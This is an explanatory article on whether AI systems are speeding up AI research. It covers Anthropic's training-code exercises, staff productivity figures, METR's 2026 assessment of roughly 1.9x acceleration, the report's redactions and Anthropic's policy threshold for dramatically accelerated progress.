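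g_A = r × g_K / (1 − r)

The worldwide stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At r = 0.7, the formula gives software progress of about 16x a year, far above most estimates of today's rate. But if compute for experiments makes up two thirds of research input and grows at the same 3.3x, software progress settles at about 3x a year.

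## Is AI already speeding up efficiency research?

AI systems can now make a small training program run dozens of times faster, but the AI companies that use them report a much smaller effect on their overall progress. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, though the estimate is very uncertain.

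### Faster training code

Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the training code for a small AI model. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Nobody outside the company has audited these results.

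A 52x speedup would shorten a three-month frontier training run to less than two days, but the exercise doesn't show that this is possible:

- The code in the exercise starts out slow, whereas a company that already uses 40% of its chips' capacity could gain at most 2.5x from faster code.
- Faster code for the same arithmetic leaves the compute multiplier at 1.
- A small program shows within minutes whether a change worked. A change to a frontier run may need an expensive test at large scale.
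- Each model starts again from the original code. The rise from 3x to 52x shows that models got better at the exercise, not that Anthropic's own training became 17 times faster.

Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its system that uses language models to write and test programs, had made one of the calculations in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up had little effect on the total. Making training three times as fast would take about 110 independent gains of 1%.

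The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test than Anthropic's exercise, because people have already removed most of the obvious waste. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the step from one record to the next. The reasoning models of the time, which are now well out of date, struggled even with detailed hints.

METR has since used the contest to compare the cost of progress by people and by AI agents, counting human labour, compute for experiments and the cost of running the AI. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, according to The Decoder. In METR's earlier tests, agents often did simple, cheap tasks faster than people, but fell behind as budgets grew and the tasks got harder. If this also holds for efficiency research, AI will take over small improvements well before it finds an advance comparable to the transformer.

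### Faster researchers

The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic was about eight times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2021–2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

METR (2026) worked out in July what eight times as much code could mean for a researcher who used to spend half the time coding. If coding and other work contribute equally, and the other work goes no faster than before, the researcher's output rises by

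8^0.5 = 2.83x

If AI mainly speeds up less important code, the gain is between 2.3x and 2.7x. It would be higher if AI also helps with the other work, and lower if AI writes more lines to do the same job. METR notes that Anthropic's internal data could at least partly show how valuable the new code is.

Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects, though with older models. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, which METR (2026) described in February, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

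Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. But METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

People's own estimates are higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3x faster with AI tools, but put the change in the value of their work at only 1.4–2x. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model put their productivity in October at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

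According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the answers from Anthropic staff very weak evidence because the staff gave them little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

### How much of the research AI does

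Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. According to Naam, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks in the same data, but completed none entirely on its own.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go only 1.35x as fast. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the actual speedup could be larger, but the 26% figure isn't enough to calculate by how much.

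OpenAI measures how often its models finish research tasks. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its models succeeded 80% of the time without help only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on coding tasks of about three hours, 12 times as long. The gap suggests that benchmark results are a poor guide to how long AI can do research alone, though it doesn't measure how far benchmarks overstate this, because the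 two sets of tasks are different.

### What more productive researchers add

Making researchers more productive speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, since experiments still need chips and part of the progress comes from larger training runs. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress this way would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or roughly 40x rather than 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate and predicts that a 40x speedup of researchers would bring much more than a doubling.

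Much of this disagreement could be about how much labour contributes to research. The table uses the earlier formula, in which labour can partly make up for missing compute. It assumes that training compute keeps growing 5x a year, that software initially improves 3x a year, and that compute for experiments doesn't change. "Overall pace" means the yearly rise in capability.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Overall pace if labour is a third of research input | Overall pace if labour is half |
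|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 12x | 1.5x | 2.0x |
| 40x | 2.0x | 3.2x |

The formula reproduces Anthropic's estimate almost exactly when labour makes up a third of the input, and gives a result closer to Redwood Research's view when labour makes up half. All the figures are lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. On these assumptions, even the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported would at most double the company's pace.

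### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Measuring the pace of AI progress directly avoids having to guess how productivity turns into progress. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and examining data on training compute, benchmark scores, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and AI use. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

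The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is equivalent to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

The data included three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but hadn't released. According to Infobae, their inclusion is why the result is higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could reasonably see a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

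The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got between 1.1x and 2.9x with other reasonable choices. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

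Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader and messier work. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. On the other hand, the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

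#### Was it compute?

Before METR's report, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and that its performance might have come from a jump in compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. METR saw Anthropic's internal compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

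If that is right, the implied gain in software efficiency is very large. Suppose compute grew 5x a year throughout and software had been improving 3x a year. For capability to rise 1.9 times as fast, software would have to improve about 35x a year. The 1.4x estimate would require about 9x. The 5x and 3x rates are industry-wide, and Anthropic's own may differ, but if compute growth stays the same, software has to account for the whole acceleration.

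METR itself says that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because efficiency research has diminishing returns and depends on compute. A 35x gain is more plausible for the checkable tasks in the index, which suit reinforcement learning, than for capability in general.

#### Was it AI?

METR, as quoted by Noahpinion, attributes "a majority (perhaps ≈80%)" of the current acceleration to AI, but says this is a guess. If the figure means 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9x estimate, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

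The guess applies to autumn 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic had earlier attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly.

If a company's progress speeds up without faster compute growth, the cause could be AI, but it could also be better researchers, better data or a lucky discovery. METR's interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace, but METR considers them hard to interpret. People told METR that AI contributes mainly by assisting humans, with some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

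#### Evidence that others can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says that most of the evidence it found most informative was redacted. The public therefore cannot check the 80% or the compute figures behind METR's most confident finding. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

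Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

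Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result probably isn't wishful thinking. But they could study only what Anthropic gave them, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant data as too sensitive.

Noahpinion objects that METR relied on Anthropic's own index rather than the better-known public one, and that judging the report takes much guesswork. On the public index, leading models have kept improving at a fairly steady rate since late 2024. This is compatible with METR's findings, because METR's data include unreleased models and Anthropic may have sped up while catching up with its rivals. Still, the 1.4x estimate, which uses models from all developers, deserves more attention than it has received.

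In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the idea that benchmarks show what AI can do in practice, and adds newer data from OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models could finish with 80% success grew far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied. He uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

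Naam's evidence weighs against the view that AI will soon do research alone. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because an assistant that often needs help can still save a researcher a lot of time. His data also come from other companies, whereas METR reviewed only Anthropic.

### Has Anthropic reached its own threshold?

Whether the speedup is slightly above or below 2x matters to Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), reaching that threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

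Anthropic's statements moved towards the threshold during 2026:

- In August, its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. From one of the leading indicators in that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x.
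- In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI. thezvi gives the card's estimate of the speedup as at least 1.5x.
- In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

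The data are too imprecise to settle this, because METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x extends well below and above 2x. METR also compared the recent pace with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic progressed faster in an earlier period, the recent pace would be a smaller multiple of that rate.

Cotra also argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR's estimate doesn't show whether it will compound, because it compares two average rates, and a one-time rise to a faster steady pace could produce the same 1.9x. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times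 during the review and it isn't confident in that finding.
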